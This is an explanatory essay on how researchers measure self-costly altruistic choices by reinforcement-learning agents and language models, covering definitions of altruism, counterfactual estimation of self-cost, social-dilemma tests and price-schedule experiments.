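# Measuring self-costly altruistic choices in multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

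## What does it mean for a trained agent to pay a cost for another?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one simulated world, and each agent's actions can raise or lower the others' rewards. Researchers sometimes report that one of these agents gave something up so that another could gain. They have reported similar behavior in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, after offering them money or points to keep or share.

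Whether a trained agent has paid a cost to help another depends on what it lost and how that loss is measured. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or help another agent, in which case it loses 2 points and the recipient gains 5. Measured in the game's points, helping is a sacrifice. But the reward the helper was trained to maximize may be different from its points in the game. If it was trained on its own points, helping lowers its reward by 2. If it was trained on the two agents' combined points, helping raises its reward by 3.

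### Agents, rewards and games

An agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high average return, the sum of all rewards from a given point on, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used a default γ of 0.99 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps, so a reward a hundred steps away had about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Discounting can change whether an act looks like a loss. An act that loses 2 points now and gains 5 a hundred steps later is a net gain of 3 without discounting, but a slight loss with it, because 5 × 0.37 is only about 1.8.

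The earlier formal framework allowed only one learner and treated any other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) extended it to several agents that all adapt. In a Markov game, the agents act step by step, and their joint actions determine the next state and each agent's payoff. Littman worked out the case of two players with exactly opposed goals. In that case, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a player cannot give up 2 to give the other 5. Helping another agent by more than the helper gives up requires a game in which the payoffs do not cancel out.

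Many of the games in this literature are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The example becomes a social dilemma if both agents can help. If both do, each earns 5 − 2 = 3. If neither does, each earns 0. If only one helps, it earns −2 and its partner earns 5. An agent therefore earns 2 points more by not helping, whatever its partner does, yet both earn more if both help than if neither does. Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone and T for exploiting a cooperator. A social dilemma requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, together with either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The example, with R = 3, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 5, meets these conditions and has both greed and fear, which makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma.

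Agents in a Markov game have no single "cooperate" action. They move, turn, collect things and may fire a beam, and researchers decide afterwards whether the whole pattern counts as cooperation. Leibo and colleagues did this by measuring a behaviour, such as how often an agent fired at its rival, and setting thresholds on it. Their labels describe policies and don't directly measure how much reward an agent gave up by taking any single action.

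### Two definitions of altruism

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out the biologists' definition of altruism as behaviour that costs the actor and benefits the recipient. Costs and benefits are changes in direct fitness, roughly the number of an individual's own offspring. Behaviour that benefits both is called mutual benefit, behaviour that benefits the actor but harms the recipient is selfishness, and behaviour that harms both is spite.

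Biologists count these effects over a whole lifetime. A favour that harms the actor at first but benefits it overall, for instance because the recipient returns it, is therefore mutual benefit, and West and colleagues say that "reciprocal altruism" is not altruistic. Biologists also count the effects in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes an act that brings the actor 10 extra offspring and its partner 20. The actor falls behind its partner, and some biologists have called this "weak altruism". But the actor would have had 10 fewer offspring if it had not acted, so it is hard to see what it sacrificed.

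Altruism in this sense does not require a motive. Sterile worker ants count as altruists of the most extreme kind because they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce.

Psychologists and most philosophers define altruism by motive. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, people act altruistically when an ultimate desire for another's well-being, meaning a desire for it for its own sake, motivates them. On this account, someone who helps in order to be admired, or to stop feeling upset, is not acting altruistically, however much they give up.

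Motives of this kind are hard to establish even in people. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks, and then asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. Batson reasoned that students who only wanted to end their own discomfort would leave when leaving was easy. Students whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for Elaine tended to volunteer either way. Comparing the conditions gave decent evidence against one selfish explanation, whereas the rate of volunteering in any single condition would have fitted either a selfish or an altruistic motive. Critics could still answer that students may expect to keep feeling bad after leaving. And when the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful",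 the pattern of helping became egoistic.

The costly-help rate is the share of opportunities to help at a self-cost in which the agent helps. Self-cost is what the agent loses by helping, compared with its best available alternative. This rate can measure altruism in roughly the biologists' sense, which is based on consequences, but not in the psychologists' sense. Counting such choices requires no view on whether a neural network has desires. The closest concept in the social sciences is behavioural altruism, which Clavien and Chapuisat describe as benefiting others at some cost to the agent, with no foreseeable way for the agent to recoup it. Their literature review is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

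Most simulated agents have no offspring, however, so researchers need a substitute for fitness. Points in the game are the natural choice, but deciding which points to count causes most of the difficulty.

### Own payoff, training reward and stated payoff

An agent's own payoff is what the task gives it for its own results, before any sharing or added bonus. Its training reward is the number that the learning algorithm increases. The two are identical in the simplest experiments, but a designer can make them differ.

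*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) separates an agent's payoff in the game from the reward it is trained on. In the game, Cleanup, five agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only while a nearby body of water stays clean enough, and cleaning it earns no points. The points are the "extrinsic" reward. The researchers add an "intrinsic" reward, which a small neural network computes from the rewards that all five players have recently received or expect to receive. The policy learns from the sum of the two. An agent that stops collecting apples to clean the water may therefore earn fewer points at that moment while its training reward rises.

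The plainest way to mix in other agents' payoffs is to add them up and train every member of the team on the same sum, which is a shared reward. Applied to the example, the two kinds of training give this:

| | Doing nothing | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's own payoff | 0 | −2 |
| Recipient's payoff | 0 | +5 |
| Helper's training reward, if it equals own payoff | 0 | −2 |
| Helper's training reward, if it equals the team's sum | 0 | +3 |

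Someone watching only the game sees the top two rows, which are the same however the designers trained the helper. But training favours acts that raise the training reward. If the helper learned from the team's total reward, its training selected for helping, and refusing would forgo 3 points of training reward. Its apparent sacrifice may therefore involve no loss of that reward.

Helping can still count as altruistic when it does not reduce an agent's training reward. Biologists use the word in a similar way. Hamilton's rule states that a gene for helping relatives can spread when b > c/r, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the helper and r how closely the two are related. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, r must exceed 0.4, so natural selection can favour helping full siblings (r = 1/2) but not cousins (r = 1/8). Biologists still call helping a sibling altruistic,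 because it lowers the helper's own expected number of offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that calling such behaviour "really selfish" reserves the word "altruistic" for behaviour that cannot evolve. Similarly, a definition of altruism that required agents to lose training reward would cover only acts that training tends to remove.

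That seems a good reason to measure self-cost in the agent's own payoff. The puzzle remains, though, because a team reward, unlike genetic relatedness, is something a designer chose. If the designer has already rewarded helping, a high costly-help rate is evidence that the training worked, but only weak evidence of anything further about the agent.

The opposite case is an agent whose training reward is its own payoff. Training discourages it from giving up 2 so that another agent gains 5, so if it does this anyway, the choice needs an explanation. The explanation may be random action. Leibo and colleagues' agents picked some of their actions at random during training, and by the end they still did so on one step in ten. An agent like that will sometimes help by accident.

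Whether a motive's source matters is also an open question in psychological accounts of altruism. In a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz hold that a desire for another's well-being can be altruistic even if it came from being rewarded, though they call such altruism "non-classical." If reinforcement-learning agents have desires at all, their desires for others' well-being would mostly be of this kind.

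Experiments with language models also involve stated payoffs, which are gains or losses described to the model that may have no effect on its training. A language model learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and developers often train it further on judgements of its answers. To use one as an agent, researchers describe a situation in a prompt and treat the reply as the action. They could state the example as "You lose 2 points, and the other player gains 5."

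In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) tried to make such payoffs real. In December 2022 they told several OpenAI models, all since superseded, that they would buy tokens, the units OpenAI bills for, and that the model could share some of them with another model, the experimenter or a charity. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, gave away a median of about 30%. Buying tokens is a real transaction, but it does not by itself change the network that wrote the answer, so the model's "loss" occurred in the story and perhaps in OpenAI's accounts.

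Johnson and Obradovich recognized that a stated payoff might not matter to a model, so they first ran a task with no other party, in which the model chose how many tokens to take or refuse. Text-davinci-003 took the maximum in 92% of trials. The three weaker models did so in fewer than one in five of their intelligible answers, so it makes little sense to call a token they give away a cost.

### Cooperation, fairness and group welfare

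Papers on multi-agent learning often report that agents cooperated, shared evenly or earned a high combined reward, but all of this can happen without any agent giving anything up.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each on its own reward alone, in a game called Gathering. Each apple an agent collects is worth 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from play for a while. Removing the rival earns no reward but leaves the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents from worlds with scarce apples fired often, much more than agents from worlds with plentiful apples. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the same work, says the agents with plentiful apples learned to "peacefully coexist". But when apples reappear faster than one agent can pick them up, removing the rival gains the shooter nothing,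 so holding fire has a self-cost of about zero.

In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf nearby is rewarded, and the reward is larger if both are there. Wolves that learn to hunt together each earn more reward, so their cooperation is mutual benefit in the biologists' sense. In both games, the researchers also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, and larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival and coordinating a hunt are both hard to learn. Some of the peaceful agents in Gathering may therefore have lacked the skill to hit a rival.

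Equality is also a poor guide to whether an agent has made a sacrifice, because the same sacrifice can make the outcome more or less equal. Suppose both agents hold 10 points and one gives up 2 so that the other gains 5. They end at 8 and 15, which is less equal than before. If the helper had started with 20, they would end at 18 and 15, which is more equal than before.

A change in total welfare doesn't show whether an agent made a self-costly choice. The total rises by 3 when the agent helps, but it also rises by 3 when an agent finds three more apples for itself. It falls when an agent gives up 2 so that another gains 1, even though that choice is self-costly.

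Wang and colleagues matched agents with similarly cooperative partners, but their measures of cooperativeness can also give high scores to selfish or unskilled agents. In Cleanup, they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. But each episode starts with no apples and none growing, so an agent that cared only about its own apples would still have to clean if nobody else did. In Harvest, where picking apples too fast stops them from growing back, they scored an agent as more cooperative the further its return fell below the group's average. An agent that forages badly therefore scores as well as one that holds back.

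## How is the cost of one act calculated?

Self-cost compares an act with the alternative that would have paid the agent best. In a given state of the game, let Qᵢ(a) be the return agent i can expect if it takes action a, counting only its own payoff. Then:

self-cost of a = max Qᵢ(a′) − Qᵢ(a)

The maximum covers every action a′ available in that state, including a itself, so self-cost is never negative. Self-cost is zero whenever the agent takes an action that attains this maximum, however much that action helps others.

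Recipient benefit uses the same alternative. If a* is the action that would have paid agent i best, and j is the recipient, then:

recipient benefit of a = Qⱼ(a) − Qⱼ(a*)

When an agent has more than two options, it matters that the cost and benefit are measured against the same alternative. Suppose the helper who can lose 2 points to give its partner 5 could also work on a joint task that earns it 1 point and its partner 4. The joint task is now a*, so helping has a self-cost of 3 and a recipient benefit of 1. Measuring the cost against the joint task and the benefit against doing nothing would give 3 and 5, but no two of the agent's options differ by those amounts. If two alternatives give the helper the same number of points but give the recipient different numbers, the benefit has no single value and a researcher should report the range.

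In very simple games, both figures can be worked out by hand. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes two such games, in which two agents are in separate rooms and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room, and the left agent can press a button that sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room. Pressing it with six apples left has a self-cost of up to 6 points. In Give apples, the button adds apples to the right room without changing the left agent's supply, so pressing it has a self-cost of about zero. Agents trained only on their own payoff did not press the button in either game, so a refusal to help is not evidence that helping had a high self-cost.

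### What the agent does next

Most games continue after the act, so Qᵢ(a) also depends on how the agent plays from then on. A researcher can assume that the agent keeps its usual policy or that it switches to its best selfish response, the policy that maximizes its own payoff against the same partners. The two assumptions can give very different costs.

Suppose an agent always helps once, either now or, if something prevents that, on the next step. It loses 2 points by helping, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it refuses now and then follows its usual policy, it loses the 2 points one step later, a discounted loss of 1.8. The self-cost of helping now is therefore only 0.2. If it could refuse and then act selfishly, it would never lose the points, and the self-cost would be 2. Calculating self-cost as if the agent returns to its usual policy after refusing therefore makes a very reliable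 helper appear to give up almost nothing.

Changing a single step can understate the cost of help that takes many steps. An agent may leave apples behind to walk twenty steps to a river and clean it. If a researcher forces one step in another direction and then hands control back, the agent turns around and resumes its walk. Each step therefore seems to cost almost nothing, though the whole trip costs the agent every apple it could have picked in that time. One remedy is to replace the whole trip with different behaviour, such as twenty steps of foraging.

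Using the helper's usual policy can also overstate the self-cost of helping. Suppose the helper loses 2 points by opening a gate to 4 points, which it habitually leaves for others. Under its usual policy, the self-cost is 2. A selfish agent would collect the 4 points on the next step, for a discounted net gain of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, so helping has no self-cost under the best selfish response.

The best selfish response seems closer to the meaning of self-cost, since it covers everything the agent could have earned, but it is much harder to find. Once the partners' policies are fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020), and a researcher can train a new agent to earn as much as possible. An exact answer would require going through every possible course of the game, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues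 (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used search and reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response and measure how badly an opponent could beat a given policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did the same for an agent that plays Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, one new agent learned while two copies of the original played with a fixed policy.

A learned response may miss a better one, so its return is only a lower bound on what a selfish agent could earn. The estimated self-cost isn't necessarily a lower bound, because self-cost is the difference between two returns. If both returns are too low, the difference can be too high or too low.

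### When the partner may return the favour

Suppose helping costs 2 points now and raises by 0.6 the chance that the partner gives back 5 points on the next step. With discount factor γ, the helper's expected change in return is:

−2 + γ × 0.6 × 5 = 3γ − 2

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the helper gains 0.7 overall. Helping then has the highest return, so its self-cost is zero and the self-cost of refusing is 0.7. At γ = 0.5 the helper loses 0.5, and at γ = 2/3 the helper breaks even. If both agents know that a round is the last, the favour can't be returned, so the helper loses the full 2 points at any discount factor. Last rounds are therefore a useful control for reciprocity.

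The 0.6 in this calculation is a property of the partner. With a partner that never returns favours, the same act has a self-cost of 2 points. A self-cost figure therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the partners and keeps their policies fixed during the measurement.

Much of an action's effect can come from how partners react to it. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, they estimated that overriding the AI's recommendation at step 10 would have led to success with 82% probability. They attributed about 46% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) also reports that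 an action often affects the outcome largely through other agents' behaviour.

A researcher can look for this by calculating self-cost twice, once with partners that react normally and once with partners that repeat their recorded actions whatever the helper does. In the returned-favour example at γ = 0.9, if the partner did not return the favour in the recording, the helper gains 0.7 with a reacting partner and loses 2 with a replayed one. The difference of 2.7 is the value of the favour expected in return. In more complicated games, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the effect carried by agents' responses and the effect with those responses held fixed do not always add up to the total effect.

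The time horizon also matters. A researcher who stopped counting before the partner's next move would put the cost at 2. Hughes and colleagues call a social dilemma intertemporal if a selfish policy always earns the most reward over a short enough period. Their version of Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, is an example. An agent that spares the last apple in a patch gives up 1 point immediately. An empty spot near that apple has a 0.005 chance of regrowing at each step, which comes to about 5% over 10 steps and 92% over 500. A 10-step measurement would miss nearly all the later reward from sparing the apple. So would a 500-step measurement with a discount factor of 0.99, because a point 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

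Selfish acts can also bring delayed rewards, as shooting a rival does in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained with less discounting shot more. Measuring rewards over a short window would therefore understate what an agent gives up by not shooting. It seems sensible to calculate self-cost both with the discount factor used in training and without discounting, since the game's score is usually undiscounted.

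### Estimating the cost by branching

Outside toy examples nobody can work out Qᵢ(a) exactly. But a simulator allows researchers to return to the same moment and try each action in turn. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, did this to train models that take in images and text to play video games better. Their procedure also gives self-cost if the researcher records each agent's own payoff separately:

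1. Save the state of the game at the moment of choice. Yang and colleagues also saved the recent observations and actions that their model used as context. For agents with an internal memory, the researcher has to save that as well, including the partners' memories.
2. Restore the saved state and force one of the available actions.
3. Let every agent continue under a frozen policy for a fixed number of steps, or until the episode ends. Yang and colleagues ran 10 decisions, including the forced one.
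4. Repeat this several times for each action and average each agent's own payoff. Yang and colleagues ran four continuations per action.
5. Find the action with the highest average for the helper. Subtract to get the self-cost, and use the recipient's averages for the same two actions to get the recipient benefit.

Yang and colleagues then rescaled the averages in each state so that the worst action scored 0 and the best scored 1. That works for training, but it would make a sacrifice of 2 points look the same as a sacrifice of 200, so self-cost has to be measured in raw points.

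Four continuations may also be far too few. If helping raises the chance of repayment from 0.2 to 0.8 in the returned-favour example, the value of the repayment at γ = 0.9 has a standard deviation of 1.8 points whether or not the agent helps. With four continuations per action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3, nearly twice the gain of 0.7 that the researcher is trying to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 takes about 100 continuations per action.

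Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, illustrate how large a role chance can play. They repeatedly saved a survival game called Craftax, ran seven continuations of 20 steps from each save, and resumed play from the end of the best one. With their stronger policy, only 3.1% of the variance in returns lay between continuations that began with different actions. This isn't evidence that actions hardly matter, because the policy picked its own first action, and in 84.9% of cases all seven continuations began with the same one. With a weaker policy that was less decided in its choices, the share of variance was 40.5%. Researchers measuring self-cost therefore have to force the agent to take the alternative actions, because an agent that nearly always helps will almost never show what refusing would have earned.

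Admoni and colleagues also reran the game with the same randomness in the environment for every continuation, and the gap between the best continuation and the average one shrank by about 69%. Sharing randomness can make a comparison between actions more precise, because some of it cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. How much it helps depends on the game. In the returned-favour example, using the same random draw to decide whether the partner repays would cut the variance of the difference by only a quarter.

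Chance also tends to inflate self-cost, because the formula uses the highest average, which is often high partly by luck. Leibo and colleagues' agents had eight actions. If all eight had the same true average reward, and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error of 1 point, the measured self-cost would still be about 1.4 points on average. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the best alternative from one batch of continuations and measuring its reward in a fresh batch. Any remaining bias then makes self-cost too low, which is the safer error when claiming that an agent made a sacrifice.

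Long continuations take a lot of compute, so one shortcut is to stop early and add an estimate of the payoff still to come. Admoni and colleagues did this with their agent's value function, the part of a trained agent that predicts future reward. Measuring self-cost, however, requires a prediction of the helper's own payoff. If the agent was trained on a shared reward, its value function predicts the team's future reward, so using it would count the other agents' gains as the helper's.

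### Does the whole game set self-interest against the group?

Researchers usually want to know whether a game is a social dilemma before they interpret any single act in it. For two players, they can check this using Leibo and colleagues' inequalities between the payoffs R, P, S and T, but in a Markov game they first have to find those payoffs. Leibo and colleagues treated each one as the long-run payoff from a pairing of policies. For Gathering, they took cooperative policies from worlds where apples were plentiful or a shot removed the rival only briefly, and defecting policies from worlds where apples were scarce and removals were long. They then sampled policies and played them against each other, one episode at a time, until the average payoffs stabilized.

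Most of the dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt, which are social dilemmas in which cooperation is not always self-costly. An agent gives up T − R by cooperating with a cooperator and P − S by cooperating with a defector. In their example of Stag Hunt, R is 4 and T is 3, so cooperating with a cooperator earns the agent 1 point more than defecting would. In their example of Chicken, S is 1 and P is 0, so cooperating with a defector also earns 1 point more.

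With more players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, which plots one player's average payoff against the number of other players who cooperate. It has one curve for cooperating and one for defecting. Where the defection curve is higher, the gap is the cost of cooperating. This gap corresponds to fear when few others cooperate and to greed when many do. For the game to be a dilemma, there must be a gap in at least one of these cases, and a player's payoff must be higher when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player cooperates alone.

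To draw the curves, Hughes and colleagues changed the games to force agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean. Both five-player games were dilemmas. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used Schelling diagrams to check its own collection of games. The curves are averages, though, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that agents may differ in their rewards, abilities and observations. In such a game, the average cost of cooperating may not match the cost to any particular agent.

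Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how strongly a game sets individual and group interests against each other. They had each of n agents keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i is then trained on:

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Each agent is trained only on its own payoff when s = 1, and all n agents have the same team reward when s = 1/n. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while still doing better by cooperating. In the two-player example, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the other agent's by 5. Helping therefore raises the helper's training reward if −2s + 5(1 − s) > 0, which means s < 5/7, or about 71%. A lower s* means that agents must share more of their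 reward before cooperating benefits them.

No such formula is available for complex games, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training. They started with a single agent and added others one at a time, all learning from their own rewards. Then they lowered s in stages, with 9,000 episodes at each stage and five separate training runs. Starting from selfish policies was deliberate, because it tests whether sharing can pull agents out of selfish habits. Their estimate was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. They tried this in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games:

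| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to just under 0.33 | 295 at s = 0.33, 540 at s = 0.29 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to just under 0.29 | 4,173 at s = 0.29, 4,613 at s = 0.25 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, as it was not a dilemma | No improvement from sharing |

At s = 0.29 in Commons Harvest, an agent's own apple counts about two and a half times as much in its training reward as another agent's apple. At s = 0.25 in Clean Up, it counts twice as much. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the difference between the two games.

 

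The Clean Up estimate depends on counting s = 0.29 as worse because its p-value of 0.06 is below the cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same estimated range. The estimates also depend on where training starts. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate, though more slowly, even at a value of s slightly above the estimated range.

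In Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues found that even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms than red ones, so choosing green is not a sacrifice overall. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, or 0.4 each. An agent that chooses green therefore gives up 0.6 points immediately. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent later gains from the green mushrooms that others eat. Their Schelling diagram also showed the group's total reward peaking with one defector, which violates their requirement that cooperation always raise the total. Agents that began training in the full group still ate mostly red mushrooms, because the learning algorithm failed to connect green ones with the delayed reward.

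All three methods describe the incentives in a game, which are the same for a generous agent and a selfish one. Some of the defectors in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup diagram defected because the researchers had removed their ability to clean. The self-interest level of 0.25 is the amount of sharing that designers had to impose on Clean Up, and it would be the same for two agents with opposite habits.

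The level also does not give the cost of any particular act in the game. Before Willis and colleagues introduced sharing, three of their selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, since no apples would grow otherwise, and left once apples appeared. After training with sharing, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its own payoff was zero, but its training reward included a portion of every apple the others picked. To measure what one more minute of cleaning cost that agent, a researcher would have to save the game at that point, send the agent to the apples instead, and count how many it picked.

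## How are costly helping choices counted?

Once researchers can calculate the self-cost of an act, they can count how often an agent accepts such a cost. The resulting rate depends heavily on whether they divide by episodes or by opportunities to help. Suppose they watch two agents for 400 episodes each, with at most one chance to help per episode. Agent A gets 100 chances and helps 30 times, while Agent B gets 40 chances and helps 20 times. A seems more helpful when measured by episode (7.5% versus 5%), but B ranks higher when measured by opportunity (50% versus 30%).

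Both calculations are correct. Help per episode measures how much help an agent's partners receive. Claims about altruism are usually about how often the agent helps when it faces the choice, and help per opportunity, the costly-help rate, measures that.

The percentage of all an agent's actions that are altruistic is harder to interpret. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) classified the actions of language-model agents in a simulated society. For two older OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini, at most 0.3% of actions were altruistic. The agents may have refused nearly every chance to help, or they may hardly ever have had one.

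### What counts as an opportunity

A strict count includes a moment only if the agent could take an action with both a positive self-cost and a benefit to the recipient. The researcher also has to decide where one opportunity ends and the next begins. If a partner is stuck for 50 steps and the agent frees it on the last one, the helping rate is 2% when each step counts as an opportunity, but 100% when the whole period does.

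André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, avoided much of this difficulty by creating the opportunities to help. Their simulated robots foraged in pairs and sometimes got stuck. A robot could free its partner by moving close and staying there, which took time away from foraging. To measure helping, André and Nolfi placed each robot at a random position with a stuck partner 100 times and tracked it for 1,000 time steps. They calculated the probability of helping per time step from how often the robot freed its partner and how long it took.

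A control version of the test, with a partner the robot could not see, measured how often it would help by accident. Robots that evolved alongside unrelated partners helped at about 15% of this chance rate, so they were avoiding stuck partners. Robots that evolved alongside clones of themselves helped at about four times the chance rate. These robots were produced by simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, but the same test would work on any trained policy.

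Staged opportunities also matter because agents can create or avoid opportunities in free play. Agent B may have had only 40 chances to help because it turned away when partners got into trouble. If it did that 60 times and each counts as a refusal, its rate drops from 50% to 20%, below A's. An agent could also raise its rate by trapping partners and then releasing them. A staged test prevents both, but it can't show how often the agent would face such a choice on its own. A free-play rate is therefore best reported with the number of opportunities.

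### Forced choices and amounts given

The simplest staged test offers one selfish option and one helpful one. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) used 17 such scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it, and presented each one to every model three times. A model's score was the share of its answers that favoured the other person. Every model faces the same opportunities to help, so every score has the same denominator.

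A forced choice doesn't show what the agent would do if it had more options. In a pilot with a third, "balanced" option, every model picked it every time. Without that option, a model that prefers to compromise has to give an answer that is scored as either selfish or generous. The score also weights very different sacrifices equally, so helping a neighbour move on a free Saturday counts as much as swimming out to a drowning stranger. And because the prompts asked the model to advise a friend, the friend, not the model, would make the sacrifice.

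Measuring the amount given allows for choices between keeping everything and giving it all away. The usual test is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. The game can distinguish an agent that gives $5 from one that gives $50, but an average of 25% could mean that every agent gave a quarter of the sum or that half of them gave half and the rest gave nothing.

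The amounts given are also easy to misread without a comparison. In *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002), students gave away 23% on average when each point they gave meant one point less for themselves. In *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents*, Daylamani-Zad and Angelides (2021) gave the same set of decisions to a program that chose at random how much to keep. It gave away about half, so by this measure alone it looks more than twice as generous as the students.

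### Price schedules

A researcher can hold the recipient's benefit fixed, raise the helper's self-cost and look for the point where helping stops. Suppose the recipient always gains 5 points, and the helper's cost rises from 1 point to 6 in steps of 1, with equally many opportunities at each cost. One agent always helps at a cost of 3 or less and never above that. Another helps half the time at every cost. Both have an overall costly-help rate of 50%, but only the first responds to the cost, and it stops helping somewhere between 3 and 4 points. The second may be acting at random, or it may be unable to tell what helping costs.

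The method comes from an experiment in which Andreoni and Miller asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous stranger, in eight or eleven decisions. A token might be worth 3 points to the student who held it and 1 point to the stranger, so the student gave up three points for each point the stranger received. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

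The table compares the average student with two ideal types. One always equalizes the two payoffs, and the other maximizes the combined total.

| Points lost per point given | Average share of tokens given | Share an equalizer gives | Share a total-maximizer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 23% | 50% | Any share |
| 2 | 21% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | 0% |
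| 4 | 9% | 80% | 0% |

In the rows from 1 to 4, a token always gives the stranger 1 point, so only the cost changes. The average barely changes between a cost of 1 and a cost of 3 because students responded to the cost in opposite ways. An equalizer gives more tokens as the cost rises, and never stops giving. If it has 40 tokens worth 3 points each to itself and 1 to the stranger, it gives away 30, so that both end up with 30 points. With the values reversed, it gives away only 10. A total-maximizer gives every token when each is worth more to the stranger than to itself, and none when each is worth less.

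Of the 176 students, 40 were perfectly selfish, 25 equalized payoffs exactly and 11 maximized the total payoff by always giving the tokens to whoever got more from them. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest type, 47% of the students were classed as selfish, 30% as equalizing payoffs and 22% as maximizing the total. A single giving rate, measured at one price of giving, could not have separated these groups.

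A schedule can also be used to check for random behaviour. If someone picks split A when B was available, they should not elsewhere pick B when they could have had A and still had points left over. Only 18 students broke this rule or a close variant, and only 3 of them did so by more than a small margin. Simulated students who chose at random contradicted themselves 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% of the time with eleven.

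One weakness of the design is that the giver's wealth changes along with the price. A student with 60 tokens worth 1 point each has 60 points, while a student with 40 tokens worth 4 points each has 160. In a simulated game, a researcher can avoid this problem by starting the helper with the same number of points every time. Another weakness is that only the 34 students in the last session saw the most extreme prices.

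A trained agent must also be able to observe the price of giving. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides let their reinforcement-learning agents observe the value of holding a token and the value of giving it. They trained a selfish agent, an equalizer and a total-maximizer, and each reproduced its expected pattern across all eleven decisions. But they had rewarded each agent for producing exactly that pattern, so the result mainly shows that agents can learn to follow a price schedule.

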